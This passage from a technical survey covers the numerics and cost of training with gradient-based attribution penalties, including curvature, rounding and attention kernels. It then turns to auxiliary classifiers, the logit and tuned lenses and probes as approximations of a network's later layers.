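| $\beta$ | Largest gap from ReLU | Peak second derivative | Slope at $x = 0.5$ | Second derivative at $x = 0.5$ |
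|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 | 0.993 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 25 | 1.000 | $2\times10^{-20}$ |

The area under the peak is always 1, because the slope rises from 0 to 1. With a large $\beta$, most units contribute almost nothing to the second derivative and a few contribute a lot. If the inputs to the units are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average second derivative is about 0.5 for both $\beta = 10$ and $\beta = 100$, but its standard deviation rises from 0.76 to 2.8, so estimates from small batches become noisier.

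A sharp softplus also shortens the range over which a second-order correction is accurate, because the remainder depends on the third derivative. The third derivative of softplus peaks at about $0.096\beta^2$, or 9.6 for $\beta = 10$. Zhang and Wang calculate peaks of 0.78 for GELU and 0.31 for SiLU, two smooth activation functions common in language models.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, cite Dombrowski and colleagues for using softplus to make attributions more stable, but note that replacing activation functions can reduce a network's performance and that the benefit is unclear for vision transformers, which already use GELU.

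### Growth with depth

Consider a chain of $L$ layers, each of which passes a single number to the next. The first derivative is the product of the layers' slopes $f_\ell'$. The second derivative is a sum with one term for each layer's curvature:

$$s'' = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\prod_{k>\ell} f_k'\Big)\, f_\ell''\,\Big(\prod_{k<\ell} f_k'\Big)^{2}.$$

The last factor is squared because a layer's curvature acts on the square of the change that reaches it. If 20 layers each have a slope of 1.2, a small change grows by a factor of $1.2^{20}$, or about 38.3. A curved operation after those layers contributes its own second derivative multiplied by $38.3^2$, or about 1,470. If each of the 20 layers also has a second derivative of $c$, their terms add up to about $5{,}960c$.

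With slopes of 0.8, the first factor is 0.012 and its square is 0.00013. The same penalty strength $\lambda$ can therefore have almost no effect in one network and far outweigh the task loss in another. Residual connections and normalisation help keep slopes near 1, so real transformers needn't behave like either example.

Zhang and Wang don't give an error bound for a whole transformer, because curvature can compound across layers, but they estimated how quickly the Hessian changes along the path of a patch. In GPT-2, the median rate fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, as one would expect if the later layers add to the curvature. In Gemma-2-2B, the medians stayed between about 0.0001 and 0.0009, with no clear trend. Each estimate used only 20 prompts, but the comparison suggests that depth alone doesn't determine how strongly curvature grows.

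### Rounding

The unit roundoff $u$ is the largest relative error from rounding a number to a floating-point format. It is about $6\times10^{-8}$ in float32, $10^{-16}$ in float64 and 0.004 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training.

Rounding is a particular problem for second differences, which estimate curvature from three values of the score:

$$s''(a) \approx \frac{s(a+h) - 2s(a) + s(a-h)}{h^2}.$$

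A smaller step reduces the approximation error, which grows with $h^2$, but increases the rounding error. The three values become nearly equal, so most of the signal cancels while their rounding errors remain, and dividing by $h^2$ enlarges those errors to roughly $u/h^2$. The best step is about $u^{1/4}$, and the smallest achievable error is about $\sqrt{u}$ when the score and its derivatives are near 1. This error is roughly $2\times10^{-4}$ in float32 and $6\times10^{-2}$ in bfloat16.

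In the tanh example, the second derivative at $a = 2$ is −0.136. If the three tanh values are rounded to bfloat16 and the rest of the calculation is exact, the estimates are:

| Step $h$ | Estimated second derivative |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | −0.19 |
| 1/8 | −0.25 |
| 1/16 | 0 |
| 1/32 | −4 |

Taking the difference of two gradients is more accurate, because it divides by $h$ instead of $h^2$. Its smallest error is about $u^{2/3}$, or $1.5\times10^{-5}$ in float32 and 0.025 in bfloat16. In float32, two ordinary backward passes therefore give a usable Hessian-vector product.

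Automatic differentiation has no step size. For tanh, it evaluates the second derivative as $-2\tanh(a)(1-\tanh^2(a))$, which gives −0.136 at $a=2$ even in bfloat16. But it still rounds every intermediate result. At $a=4$, tanh is 0.9993, which bfloat16 rounds to 1, so the formula gives zero instead of −0.0027. Zhang and Wang kept gradients in float32 and used mixed precision elsewhere.

Even when the derivative is accurate, rounding can also erase the optimiser's update to a weight. In bfloat16, adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 gives 1. Training software often keeps a float32 copy of the weights for this reason.

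### Evidence from physics-informed networks

Researchers have measured how numerical precision affects this kind of training in physics-informed neural networks. Such a network represents the solution of a differential equation, and its loss measures how far its derivatives with respect to its inputs are from satisfying the equation. Training must therefore differentiate through those derivatives, as training with an attribution penalty does.

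In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a convection equation, which describes a pattern moving at constant speed. Switching from float32 to float64 reduced the average relative error from 0.69 to 0.006. They attribute the float32 failures to early stopping by L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from changes in the gradient. L-BFGS stops when an update falls below $10^{-7}$, and float32 rounding makes this happen too soon. When they continued a stalled run in float64, the error fell steeply.

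*Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (He and Yuan, 2026) repeated the comparison from matched random starts and counted an error below 0.05 as a success. On a hard convection problem, float64 raised the number of successes only from zero to one in five. That count understates the improvement, because all five float32 errors were between 0.80 and 1.01, while four of the five float64 errors were between 0.045 and 0.080. On a wave equation, float64 reduced the median error over ten starts from 0.125 to 0.045, but three starts succeeded only in float32.

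A separate experiment by He and Yuan, with repeated calls to L-BFGS, varied both the precision and the stopping threshold. The median errors on the convection problem were:

| Stopping threshold | float32 | float64 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 1.006 | 1.005 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.720 | 0.314 |

At the looser threshold, precision made almost no difference. Tightening the threshold helped in both formats, so the stopping rule caused part of the problem. Float64 took about seven times as long at the looser threshold and nine times at the tighter one. The tests ran on a consumer graphics card, which is usually slow at float64, so the slowdown may be smaller on data-centre hardware.

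Other results also suggest that the precision needed depends on the optimiser. *Comparison of neural and spline representations for physics-informed learning* (2026) reports that double precision reduced the error on a Poisson equation about tenfold, but took much longer. It notes that quasi-Newton optimisers may need higher precision because they estimate the Hessian from differences of gradients. *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) used a different optimiser and reached a relative error of $4.75\times10^{-7}$ on Burgers' equation in 9.8 seconds, in float32.

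Float32 therefore doesn't prevent accurate training through derivatives. None of these experiments used an attribution penalty, but such a penalty rarely needs an error as small as $10^{-6}$. Lower precision is riskier. Xu and colleagues found that two specialised architectures solved the convection problem in float32 but failed in TF32, which keeps only about three decimal digits.

### The length of a gradient at zero

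Some penalties use the length of the whole gradient $g$ instead of its component along one direction. The derivative of $\lVert g\rVert$ with respect to $g$ is $g/\lVert g\rVert$, which is undefined when $g = 0$. If code computes the length as the square root of a sum of squares, the chain rule then multiplies an infinite slope by zero. This produces NaN ("not a number"), which spreads to every weight whose update includes it. Some library functions for the length avoid this by returning a derivative of zero at $g = 0$.

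Gradients are often exactly zero. A ReLU readout has zero gradient on any example for which all its units are off, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence has zero gradient at the unpatched model.

Very small gradients cause numerical problems too. The vector $g/\lVert g\rVert$ has length 1 however small $g$ is, so if $g$ is mostly rounding error, the penalty acts at full strength in an almost random direction. The second derivative of $\lVert g\rVert$ also grows in proportion to $1/\lVert g\rVert$.

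Squaring the length removes the problem, because the derivative of $\lVert g\rVert^2$ is $2g$, which shrinks smoothly to zero as $g$ does. If the penalty must use the length itself, $\sqrt{\lVert g\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$ is a common substitute. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, its second derivative can still reach 10,000. In float16, another 16-bit format, $10^{-8}$ rounds to zero, so the NaN returns.

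### Memory and time

For a network made mostly of matrix multiplications, one can estimate the computation by counting matrix products. Ordinary training takes three per layer. The forward pass takes one, and the backward pass takes one for the gradient it sends to the previous layer and one for the gradient of the weights. With a gradient penalty, each readout layer takes six:

| Training method | Before the final backward pass | Final backward pass | Total |
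|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient penalty, two backward passes | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Gradient penalty, forward mode | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Perturbation penalty | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The final backward pass takes four products because it differentiates both the forward computation and the penalty computation. The encoder still takes three per layer, so a penalty halfway through a network increases the total number of products by about half.

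Measured times are often higher than this count suggests. Zhang and Wang found that a Hessian-vector correction took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching on three models. Their timings for scoring edges were less consistent. On GPT-2, the time rose from 1.6 to 5.8 seconds with one correction step, but only to 4.5 seconds with five steps. Five steps involve more arithmetic than one, so fixed overhead or variation between runs must have affected these figures.

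Mehrpanah and colleagues report that explicit penalties on a network's curvature with respect to its input make training take about four times as long, based on timings of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and a vision transformer. A penalty on a single internal direction should add less time, especially if it applies only to the last few layers.

The second backward pass also needs more memory. An ordinary backward pass can discard each layer's stored activation after using it. Software that differentiates twice must keep those activations and record the operations of the first backward pass, including the gradient that arrived at each layer. This roughly doubles the number of stored values for layers made of matrix products. Discarding some of these values and recomputing them later saves memory but takes more time.

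### Fused attention kernels

Attention is often the largest part of the memory use. A straightforward implementation stores a weight for every pair of positions. With 32 heads, 4,096 tokens and two bytes per number, the weights take about 1.07 GB per layer for a single sequence. The second backward pass can require several arrays of that size.

FlashAttention and similar fused kernels avoid storing these arrays by processing the positions in blocks and recomputing the weights during the backward pass. That backward pass is hand-written, so differentiating twice requires another hand-written derivative, which the common kernels have generally lacked. PyTorch releases up to at least 2025 raised an error when a user requested a second derivative through their built-in fused attention.

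The usual workaround is an unfused implementation, which software can differentiate repeatedly. Only the readout needs it, because the encoder is differentiated once. In the sycophancy experiment, with the penalty after layer 17 of 32, the first 17 layers could keep a fused kernel.

A custom kernel can also produce a wrong second derivative without raising an error. If it returns a gradient without recording how that gradient depends on its inputs, the software treats the gradient as a constant and omits part of the second derivative. Comparing the result with that of unfused attention on a short input would reveal the error.

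### Cheaper ways to compute the same derivative

Forward mode computes the derivative along $v$ during the forward pass, which replaces the first backward pass. The final backward pass must still differentiate the result, so the number of matrix products is unchanged. The second derivatives are also unchanged, so ReLU still has no curvature and large slopes still multiply through the layers.

Whether forward or backward mode takes less compute depends on the penalty. One forward-mode pass gives the derivative of every logit along a single direction, which suits a classifier with many classes. For a penalty on several concept directions, backward mode is a better fit because one pass gives the derivative of a single score along every direction. Forward mode also needs a rule for each operation, so a fused kernel may not support it either.

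When the goal is only to measure curvature along one direction, no backward pass is necessary. Each layer can carry its activation $h$ and the first and second derivatives along that direction, $\dot h$ and $\ddot h$. An activation function $f$ updates the derivatives to

$$f'(h)\,\dot h \quad\text{and}\quad f''(h)\,\dot h^2 + f'(h)\,\ddot h.$$

A matrix multiplication acts on all three separately, so each layer takes three matrix products. Software can discard each layer's values once the next layer has used them. The method gives the second-order correction for one component at a time, so it doesn't help much when there are thousands of components.

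Random projections reduce the computation when a penalty covers many outputs. Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, train an image generator against a critic that gives separate scores to different parts of a picture. They want to penalise the sum of all squared entries in the critic's Jacobian $J$, which would normally take a backward pass for each score. Instead, they multiply the scores by random signs $r$, add them up and take one gradient. On average, this gives the right answer:

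$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J^{\top} r\rVert^2 = \sum_{p,q} J_{pq}^2.$$

The random signs that Dreyer and colleagues used for class logits work the same way. In the earlier example with two logits, the penalty averages 18, but each draw gives either 0 or 36. The projection replaces many backward passes with one noisy estimate, but training still has to differentiate that estimate again.

Li and colleagues also say it is common to apply gradient penalties only on some training steps. Using the penalty on every fourth step cuts its extra computation by three quarters. Keeping its average strength the same requires multiplying the penalty by four on those steps, so its updates are larger but less frequent.

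### Changing the derivative or the update

Smooth activation functions provide the curvature that ReLU lacks, and higher precision reduces rounding errors. Neither prevents growth with depth, and with either one, a penalty can still reduce a gradient by saturating a unit.

Clipping limits the length of the gradient that the optimiser uses. This prevents a single huge step, but can also suppress learning of the task. For example, if the task gradient has length 1 and the penalty gradient has length 1,470 at right angles to it, clipping their sum to length 1 shrinks the task gradient's contribution to about 0.0007. Clipping the penalty gradient alone avoids this, but requires computing the two gradients separately. Clipping can't repair a NaN, because the length of a vector containing a NaN is also NaN.

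A stop-gradient treats a chosen quantity as a constant during the backward pass, so its effect depends on which quantity is chosen. With gradient times activation, Fel and colleagues found that training switches to removing the concept from the activation once the gradient through the activation factor is strong enough. Applying a stop-gradient to the activation factor prevents this, but training the readout still requires second derivatives.

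Treating the attribution gradient as a constant removes the second derivatives, but it also changes what the penalty trains. In the two-weight ReLU readout, the attribution $w_1w_2z$ is 1. If $w_1w_2$ is held constant, half the squared attribution has a derivative of 1 with respect to $z$ and 0 with respect to both weights. The penalty then trains the encoder to remove the concept, not the readout's weights, although a reliance penalty is meant to do the opposite. The plain gradient penalty becomes a constant and trains nothing.

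A stop-gradient at the activation also doesn't prevent saturation inside the readout. If the readout is $\tanh(wz)$ with $w = 2$ and $z = 1$, gradient descent on the penalty increases $w$ and moves the unit further into the flat part of the curve, even with $z$ held constant. Perturbation penalties can still detect the readout's dependence on $z$ if the perturbation is large enough. They take about as much arithmetic as a gradient penalty, but work with kernels that support only first derivatives.

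Mehrpanah and colleagues propose reducing curvature with a larger learning rate, which adds almost no computation. They prove, under assumptions that include training near convergence, that this tends to lower a network's largest curvature with respect to its input. Their experiments with convolutional networks and vision transformers support this for gradient attributions. The method can make those attributions more stable, but it can't make a network ignore a chosen concept. A concept-specific penalty would need much less computation with a small auxiliary classifier in place of the readout, provided that the classifier's gradients match those of the layers it replaces.

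## Auxiliary classifiers as approximations of the later layers

In a 48-layer language model, an auxiliary classifier at layer 20 might replace the remaining 28 layers with a single matrix multiplication. It can substitute for those layers only if it produces nearly the same outputs on the inputs of interest. Even then, its gradients may differ from theirs, as the next section discusses.

### Predicting the label or the network's output

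Suppose an image classifier calls every dog in the snow a wolf. An auxiliary classifier trained on the network's own output will learn to make the same mistake, so it approximates the later layers. One trained on the true labels does not approximate them, because it will learn to call these animals dogs as long as the activation contains enough information to identify them.

The two targets can lead to different probabilities even when the network's top answer is right. Suppose 90% of the pictures with a certain activation show dogs, but the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6. The best classifier for predicting labels outputs 0.9, and the best one for predicting the network outputs 0.6. Training on the network's output usually minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

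$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ is the network's probability for answer $v$ and $q(v)$ is the auxiliary classifier's. Since the divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, a classifier that received the whole activation would, with enough data and capacity, learn to reproduce the readout on inputs like those in its training data.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) gives a related reason for using the model's output as the target, which is that true labels encourage a probe to extract information the model has not learned to use.

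### Linear probes at every layer

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) trains a separate linear classifier on each layer's activation to predict the true class. For an activation $h$, the probe outputs $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$. Fitting $W$ and $b$ is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. No gradient passes from the probes into the network, so training them doesn't change the network.

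Their main example was ResNet-50, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. They averaged each channel over the picture to keep the probes small. The probes' error rates on new pictures were:

| Position of the probe | Error |
|---|---|
| Input | 0.99 |
| After block 1 | 0.94 |
| After block 4 | 0.87 |
| After block 8 | 0.77 |
| After block 12 | 0.57 |
| After block 14 | 0.41 |
| After block 16, the last | 0.31 |

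No layer can add information about the picture, but the error falls at almost every block because the layers convert the information into a form that a linear classifier can use.

These error rates don't measure agreement with the network. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 31% of pictures could agree on as few as 38% of them, if they never made a mistake on the same picture. In another experiment, Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained digit classifier, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% over its random layers. The network's own output was close to guesswork, so the probes were solving the task without approximating the readout.

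### Heads that take part in training

Some auxiliary classifiers, usually called heads, help train the network by sending gradients back into the encoder. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, had two such heads at intermediate layers, and its designers discarded them after training. Deep supervision attaches heads to many intermediate layers. In layer-by-layer training, each layer learns only from its own head and then stays fixed while the next layer learns.

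These heads are normally trained to predict the true label. In layer-by-layer training, the later layers haven't been trained when a head learns, so the head and the later layers can agree only because they learn the same task from related activations. Alain and Bengio even found that the auxiliary head in Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, was slightly more accurate than the main classifier during the first part of training.

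### The logit lens

In a language model, the last step multiplies the final activation by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ that produces one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies this step to an earlier activation. Each layer $k$ adds an update $F_k$ to the residual stream, so the final logits are

$$\mathrm{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k\ge \ell} F_k\Big]\,W_U,$$

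where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and Norm is the model's final normalisation. The logit lens sets the sum to zero. It has nothing to train, but it assumes that the earlier layer stores information in the same coordinates as the last one.

Suppose the first coordinate of the final activation supports "Mary" and the second supports "John". If an earlier layer stores the evidence in the opposite order and the later layers swap the coordinates, an earlier activation of $(0, 2)$ becomes $(2, 0)$ and the model outputs "Mary", but applying the logit lens to $(0, 2)$ gives "John".

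Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read rather than a plausible next token. They also averaged the lens's predictions over a large sample of text and compared the result with the average final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the divergence between the average final outputs of Pythia's 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter models was 0.0068 bits.

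### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues fitted an affine map for each layer and placed it before the normalisation and unembedding:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}\big[A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell\big]\,W_U.$$

With $W_U$ fixed, the constant $b_\ell$ can make up for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_\ell$ can convert one layer's coordinates into another's. In the example above, an $A_\ell$ that swaps the two coordinates would make the lens match the model exactly.

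Training minimises the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution. Each map starts as the identity, so the tuned lens starts as the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in all. The learning rate started at 1.0, or 0.25 if the lens kept the model's last layer, and fell linearly. They used text from the validation set of each model's original training data where possible, and otherwise usually from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Fitting a full set of maps took less than an hour on eight A40 GPUs.

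On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens. Perplexity measures how well a lens predicts the actual next token. The tuned lens was also much less biased relative to the model's final output, which is more direct evidence that it approximates the later layers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) applied the tuned lens to recurrent language models.

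*L³* (2026) trains a new unembedding and normalisation for every layer, starting both from the model's own. It minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which reverses the order of the two distributions in the tuned lens's loss, and trains for 500 epochs on only about 4.2 million tokens. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembeddings, despite having more parameters than the affine maps, needed more training steps and larger batches, and often ended with worse perplexity.

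### Linear shortcuts and early exit

An approximation can also aim at a later activation instead of the output. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted a matrix $A$ between two layers $\ell$ and $m$ by least squares:

$$\min_A \sum_i \lVert A h_\ell^{(i)} - h_m^{(i)}\rVert^2.$$

Fitting the matrix $A$ used one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, far less data than the tuned lens needs. If the target layer $m$ is the last layer, the model's own unembedding turns the output of $A$ into a prediction. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) replaces $A$ with the product of two thin matrices that reduce the activation to 1% of its width. At that width, squared error favours keeping the directions with the most variance, which aren't necessarily the ones that most affect the model's output.

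For the largest GPT-2, whose activations have 1,600 coordinates, the designs differ in size as follows:

| Design | Training target | Fitted numbers per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | none | 0 |
| Two thin matrices | later activation | 51,200 |
| Linear shortcut | later activation | 2.56 million |
| Tuned lens | output distribution | 2.56 million |
| New unembedding | output distribution | about 80 million |

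On the largest GPT-2, a model from 2019, the linear shortcut's top token matched the model's at only 28% to 45% of positions in the early layers. Up to layer 44 of 48, its agreement with the model was more than 20 percentage points higher than the logit lens's.

Such predictions can be used for early exit, where the model stops at the first layer that gives a confident enough answer. Yom Din and colleagues stopped the model when the gap between the two highest probabilities passed a threshold. With the threshold set for 95% agreement with the full model, the two models they tested still ran most of their 24 layers. The shortcut saved 3.3 layers in a smaller GPT-2, compared with 1.4 for the logit lens, and 4.8 layers in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, compared with 3.5 for the logit lens.

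### Measuring agreement

Agreement on the top answer and KL divergence can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose the network gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A classifier that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has the same top answer, but a divergence of 1.7 bits. One that outputs 0.49 and 0.51 has a different top answer, but a divergence of only 0.035 bits. The appropriate measure depends on the target score. If the score is a logit difference, the classifier's relative probabilities must be accurate, so top-answer agreement is too weak a test.

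The two measures also change differently with depth. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied both lenses to protein models, which predict amino acids instead of words. Agreement with the final top answer was often fairly high in early layers and stayed stable through much of the network. The KL divergence changed little at first and fell mainly in the later layers. These layers therefore seem to adjust the probabilities more often than they change the top answer.

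A classifier can partly agree with the network without using any information from the activation. If it ignores its input, it minimises the average KL divergence by always outputting the network's average distribution, which favours common words. High agreement in early layers could therefore reflect only how often the network predicts these words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) investigated a related concern, that common tokens dominate the training loss and bias the tuned lens towards them. After masking the loss on these tokens, it concluded that the early predictions reflected information in the activations. Comparing a lens's agreement with that of the average distribution would show how much the activation contributes.

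To test the lens against something other than the final output, Belrose and colleagues compared each example's prediction depth, the layer after which the top answer stops changing, with how late in training Pythia-12B settled on its answer. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they reported, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it ranged from −0.34 to 0.62 and was lower on eight of the tasks. Depth measured with the tuned lens therefore seems to partly reflect an example's difficulty.

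Recent papers use tuned lenses on newer models, but often measure something other than agreement with the model's output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) applies them to models including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, on sequences from a random process with known probabilities. It reports the divergence between the lens's predictions and those probabilities. A lens could do well on this measure by matching the known probabilities where the model's output does not.

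### Inputs unlike the training data

An approximation fitted on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts that researchers often want to explain. Yom Din and colleagues tested a mild change in text by fitting shortcuts on Wikipedia and applying them to news, and the reverse. In GPT-2, top-answer agreement was on average 5.5% lower in one direction and 8% lower in the other than with shortcuts fitted on the test corpus. In BERT it hardly changed. Both corpora consist of edited English sentences, so these results provide little evidence about code, arithmetic or adversarial prompts.

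A probe fitted on one model can still approximate the later layers after that model is fine-tuned. Belrose and colleagues fitted a tuned lens on LLaMA-13B and used it on Vicuna-13B, a version fine-tuned for conversation. On general text, its divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens fitted on Vicuna. On conversations, they found no significant difference.

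The later layers are harder to approximate on prompts with misleading examples. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models a classification task preceded by worked examples with wrong answers. The tuned lens performed above chance at an early layer, but the models' final answers were no better than chance. The later layers had undone a partly correct prediction, and the early-layer lens missed that effect. Averaging the lens's error over ordinary text can hide such failures if the later layers rarely overturn the answer there.

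The benefit of tuning also depends on the data. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses in a study of yes-or-no questions, and its results changed little in a test with 100 prompts and one random seed. *LatentLens* (2026) fitted tuned lenses at the positions where a language model receives parts of an image, using about 1.15 million positions from 2,000 pictures. The share of interpretable predictions rose by 1.8 percentage points for one pair of language and image models and fell for the other three. One possible reason is that a model's output at an image position is often not a meaningful prediction of the next word, which would make it a poor training target.

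### How much capacity

A classifier that is too simple can't reproduce what the later layers compute. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the later layers output "yes" if the product of the coordinates is positive and "no" otherwise. The affine classifier with the lowest KL divergence gives both outputs a probability of 0.5 on every input. A classifier with a small hidden layer can compute the product and match the network exactly.

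That match makes the larger classifier a good replacement for the later layers, but it doesn't show that the activation already contained the answer, because the classifier did the multiplication itself. If the true label depended on the product but the network used only the first coordinate, a flexible classifier trained on the labels would learn to compute the product, which the network never does. Training on the network's output instead would no longer reward computing the product. But the classifier can still rely on the wrong one of two features that always occur together, like the transcoder in the earlier example with equal inputs.

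A tuned lens can also skip steps, even though it is affine. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes an objection based on prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such as asking how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. On such prompts, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer, while a researcher might hope to see "heart". This is a fault only if the researcher wants to read intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* instead proposes the Jacobian lens, which averages the network's own derivatives and belongs with the methods in the next section.

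Better prediction can also make a lens less useful for planning interventions. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used lens-based scores to choose the layer at which to steer Gemma-2-2B. The logit lens picked the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five kinds of task, while the tuned lens did so for only one. For analogies, the tuned lens picked layer 21, where steering was 8% as effective as at layer 24. The paper attributes the difference to the logit lens directly measuring what steering uses.

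Linear classifiers can also have too much capacity. An affine classifier with $d$ inputs can fit any two-way labelling of $d+1$ examples in general position. The first layers of Inception v3 have a few million features, more than its training set has images, so a linear probe on all of them could fit random labels. Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 randomly chosen features per layer. They also avoided probes with several layers, because training these is not a convex problem and may not find the best fit.

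Control tasks test for this kind of memorisation. As Barez and colleagues explain, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task, which gives the probe's selectivity. Suppose a linear probe gets 90% on the real task and 60% on the control, while a deeper one gets 93% and 88%. The deeper probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is 5 points instead of 30, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the activation.

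A probe can have high selectivity and still compute the feature itself. For example, the small classifier that multiplies two coordinates may be unable to memorise thousands of random labels, so its selectivity would be high even though the activation didn't contain the product. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing a probe with one trained on random representations. Even these can support high accuracy, as in the untrained digit classifier, whose random layers supported 98%. Another check is minimum description length, which weighs the probe's complexity against its accuracy and so favours information that a simple probe can extract.

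A larger classifier can't make up for information missing from its input. The model's later layers can use the activations at every position in the text, but the lenses and shortcuts above use one position at a time. In the John-and-Mary task, later attention heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. If the last position contains no information that identifies Mary before then, a classifier that reads only that position can't predict the name reliably, however large it is.

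On ordinary text, this limit may matter less than the lack of nonlinearity. Yom Din and colleagues replaced only the attention in the later layers of a 24-layer GPT-2 with linear maps, which stopped those layers from moving information between positions. From about layer 7 onwards, this matched the full model's top answer more often than a linear shortcut over whole layers did. It also did less damage than replacing the MLPs or the normalisation. They suggest that late attention adds important information only in more delicate cases. Sentences that require copying a particular name may be such cases.

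## Attributing features through an approximation

Replacing the later layers with an auxiliary classifier makes gradients much easier to compute. But the classifier's gradients can differ from those of the layers it replaces, even if their outputs agree on every example. Attributing features in the real network therefore requires testing the classifier's gradients against the network, training the classifier to match the network's gradients, or using measured effects instead of gradients.

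### A gradient in closed form

Take a linear classifier that gives class $k$ the logit $W_k\cdot z + b_k$ and converts the logits into probabilities $p_k$ with a softmax. The gradient of the probability of class $c$ is

$$\nabla_z\, p_c = p_c\Big(W_c - \sum_k p_k W_k\Big).$$

This gradient is $p_c$ times the difference between the class's weight row and the probability-weighted average of all the rows. Its dot product with a concept direction $v$ is the attribution $\phi$. For example, suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the products $W_k\cdot v$ are 2, 0 and −1. The weighted average is 0.8, so for the first class $\phi = 0.5 \times (2 - 0.8) = 0.6$.

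Everything in the formula is available after one forward pass through the classifier, so a training loss can include $\phi^2$ and be differentiated with one ordinary backward pass. This requires no second derivatives of the later layers, so they can still use fast attention kernels.

The formula still has the saturation problem. If the same classifier becomes more confident, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, $\phi$ falls to 0.049 without any change in the weights. Penalising a difference between two logits avoids this, because the derivative of that difference along $v$ is $(W_a - W_b)\cdot v$ for every input. That expression doesn't contain $z$, so the penalty trains only the classifier.

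The larger problem is that the penalty limits the classifier's reliance on the concept, not the readout's. If the encoder is frozen, training changes only $W$, which the network doesn't use to produce its output, so the network behaves exactly as before. If the penalty reaches the encoder, the encoder can change in ways that affect only the classifier. Suppose two coordinates both carry the concept, and the classifier uses one while the readout uses the other. The encoder can satisfy the penalty by removing the concept from the classifier's coordinate, and the readout will still use the concept from the other coordinate.

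### Auxiliary heads that counter shortcuts

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, also attach a small auxiliary head to an early layer, but they use its output instead of its gradient as an attribution. The method alternates between two kinds of training:

1. Train the main network on the true labels, and train the head to predict the same labels from the early layer.
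2. At regular intervals, hold the head fixed and train the layers below it until the head gives every class the same probability.

A small head at an early layer can use only features that are easy to compute. Removing these features forces the later layers to find others. Nobody has to identify the shortcut features in advance, and training uses only first derivatives. Tiwari and Shenoy report a relative improvement of about 11% on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong.

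The sieve doesn't require the head's gradient to match the readout's, because a readout can't use information that is no longer in the activation. But information that the small head can't decode may remain in a form that the later layers can use. The method also assumes that easy features are bad, so it may remove colour even when colour distinguishes two species of bird.

In *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, Tiwari and colleagues (2023) use early heads only to find problem examples. They train a small student network to imitate a larger one, and find that the early heads tend to make confident mistakes on examples where a shortcut misleads the student. They then change how much those examples count in training. This works even if the head's gradients are wrong, as long as it makes its mistakes on examples where the shortcut misleads the student.

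### Equal outputs, different attributions

Suppose two features are equal on every training example, $z_1 = z_2$, and the readout is $s = 2z_1$. Any linear probe whose weights add up to 2 reproduces $s$ exactly on these examples. A light penalty on the squared weights favours equal ones, because $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ is smaller than $2^2 + 0^2 = 4$. The probe therefore learns $z_1 + z_2$, which gives half the credit to $z_2$ even though $z_2$ has no effect on the readout.

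If both features are 1 and we patch $z_1$ to 3, the readout rises by 4, but the probe predicts a rise of 2. If we patch $z_2$ to 3 instead, the readout doesn't change, but the probe again predicts a rise of 2.

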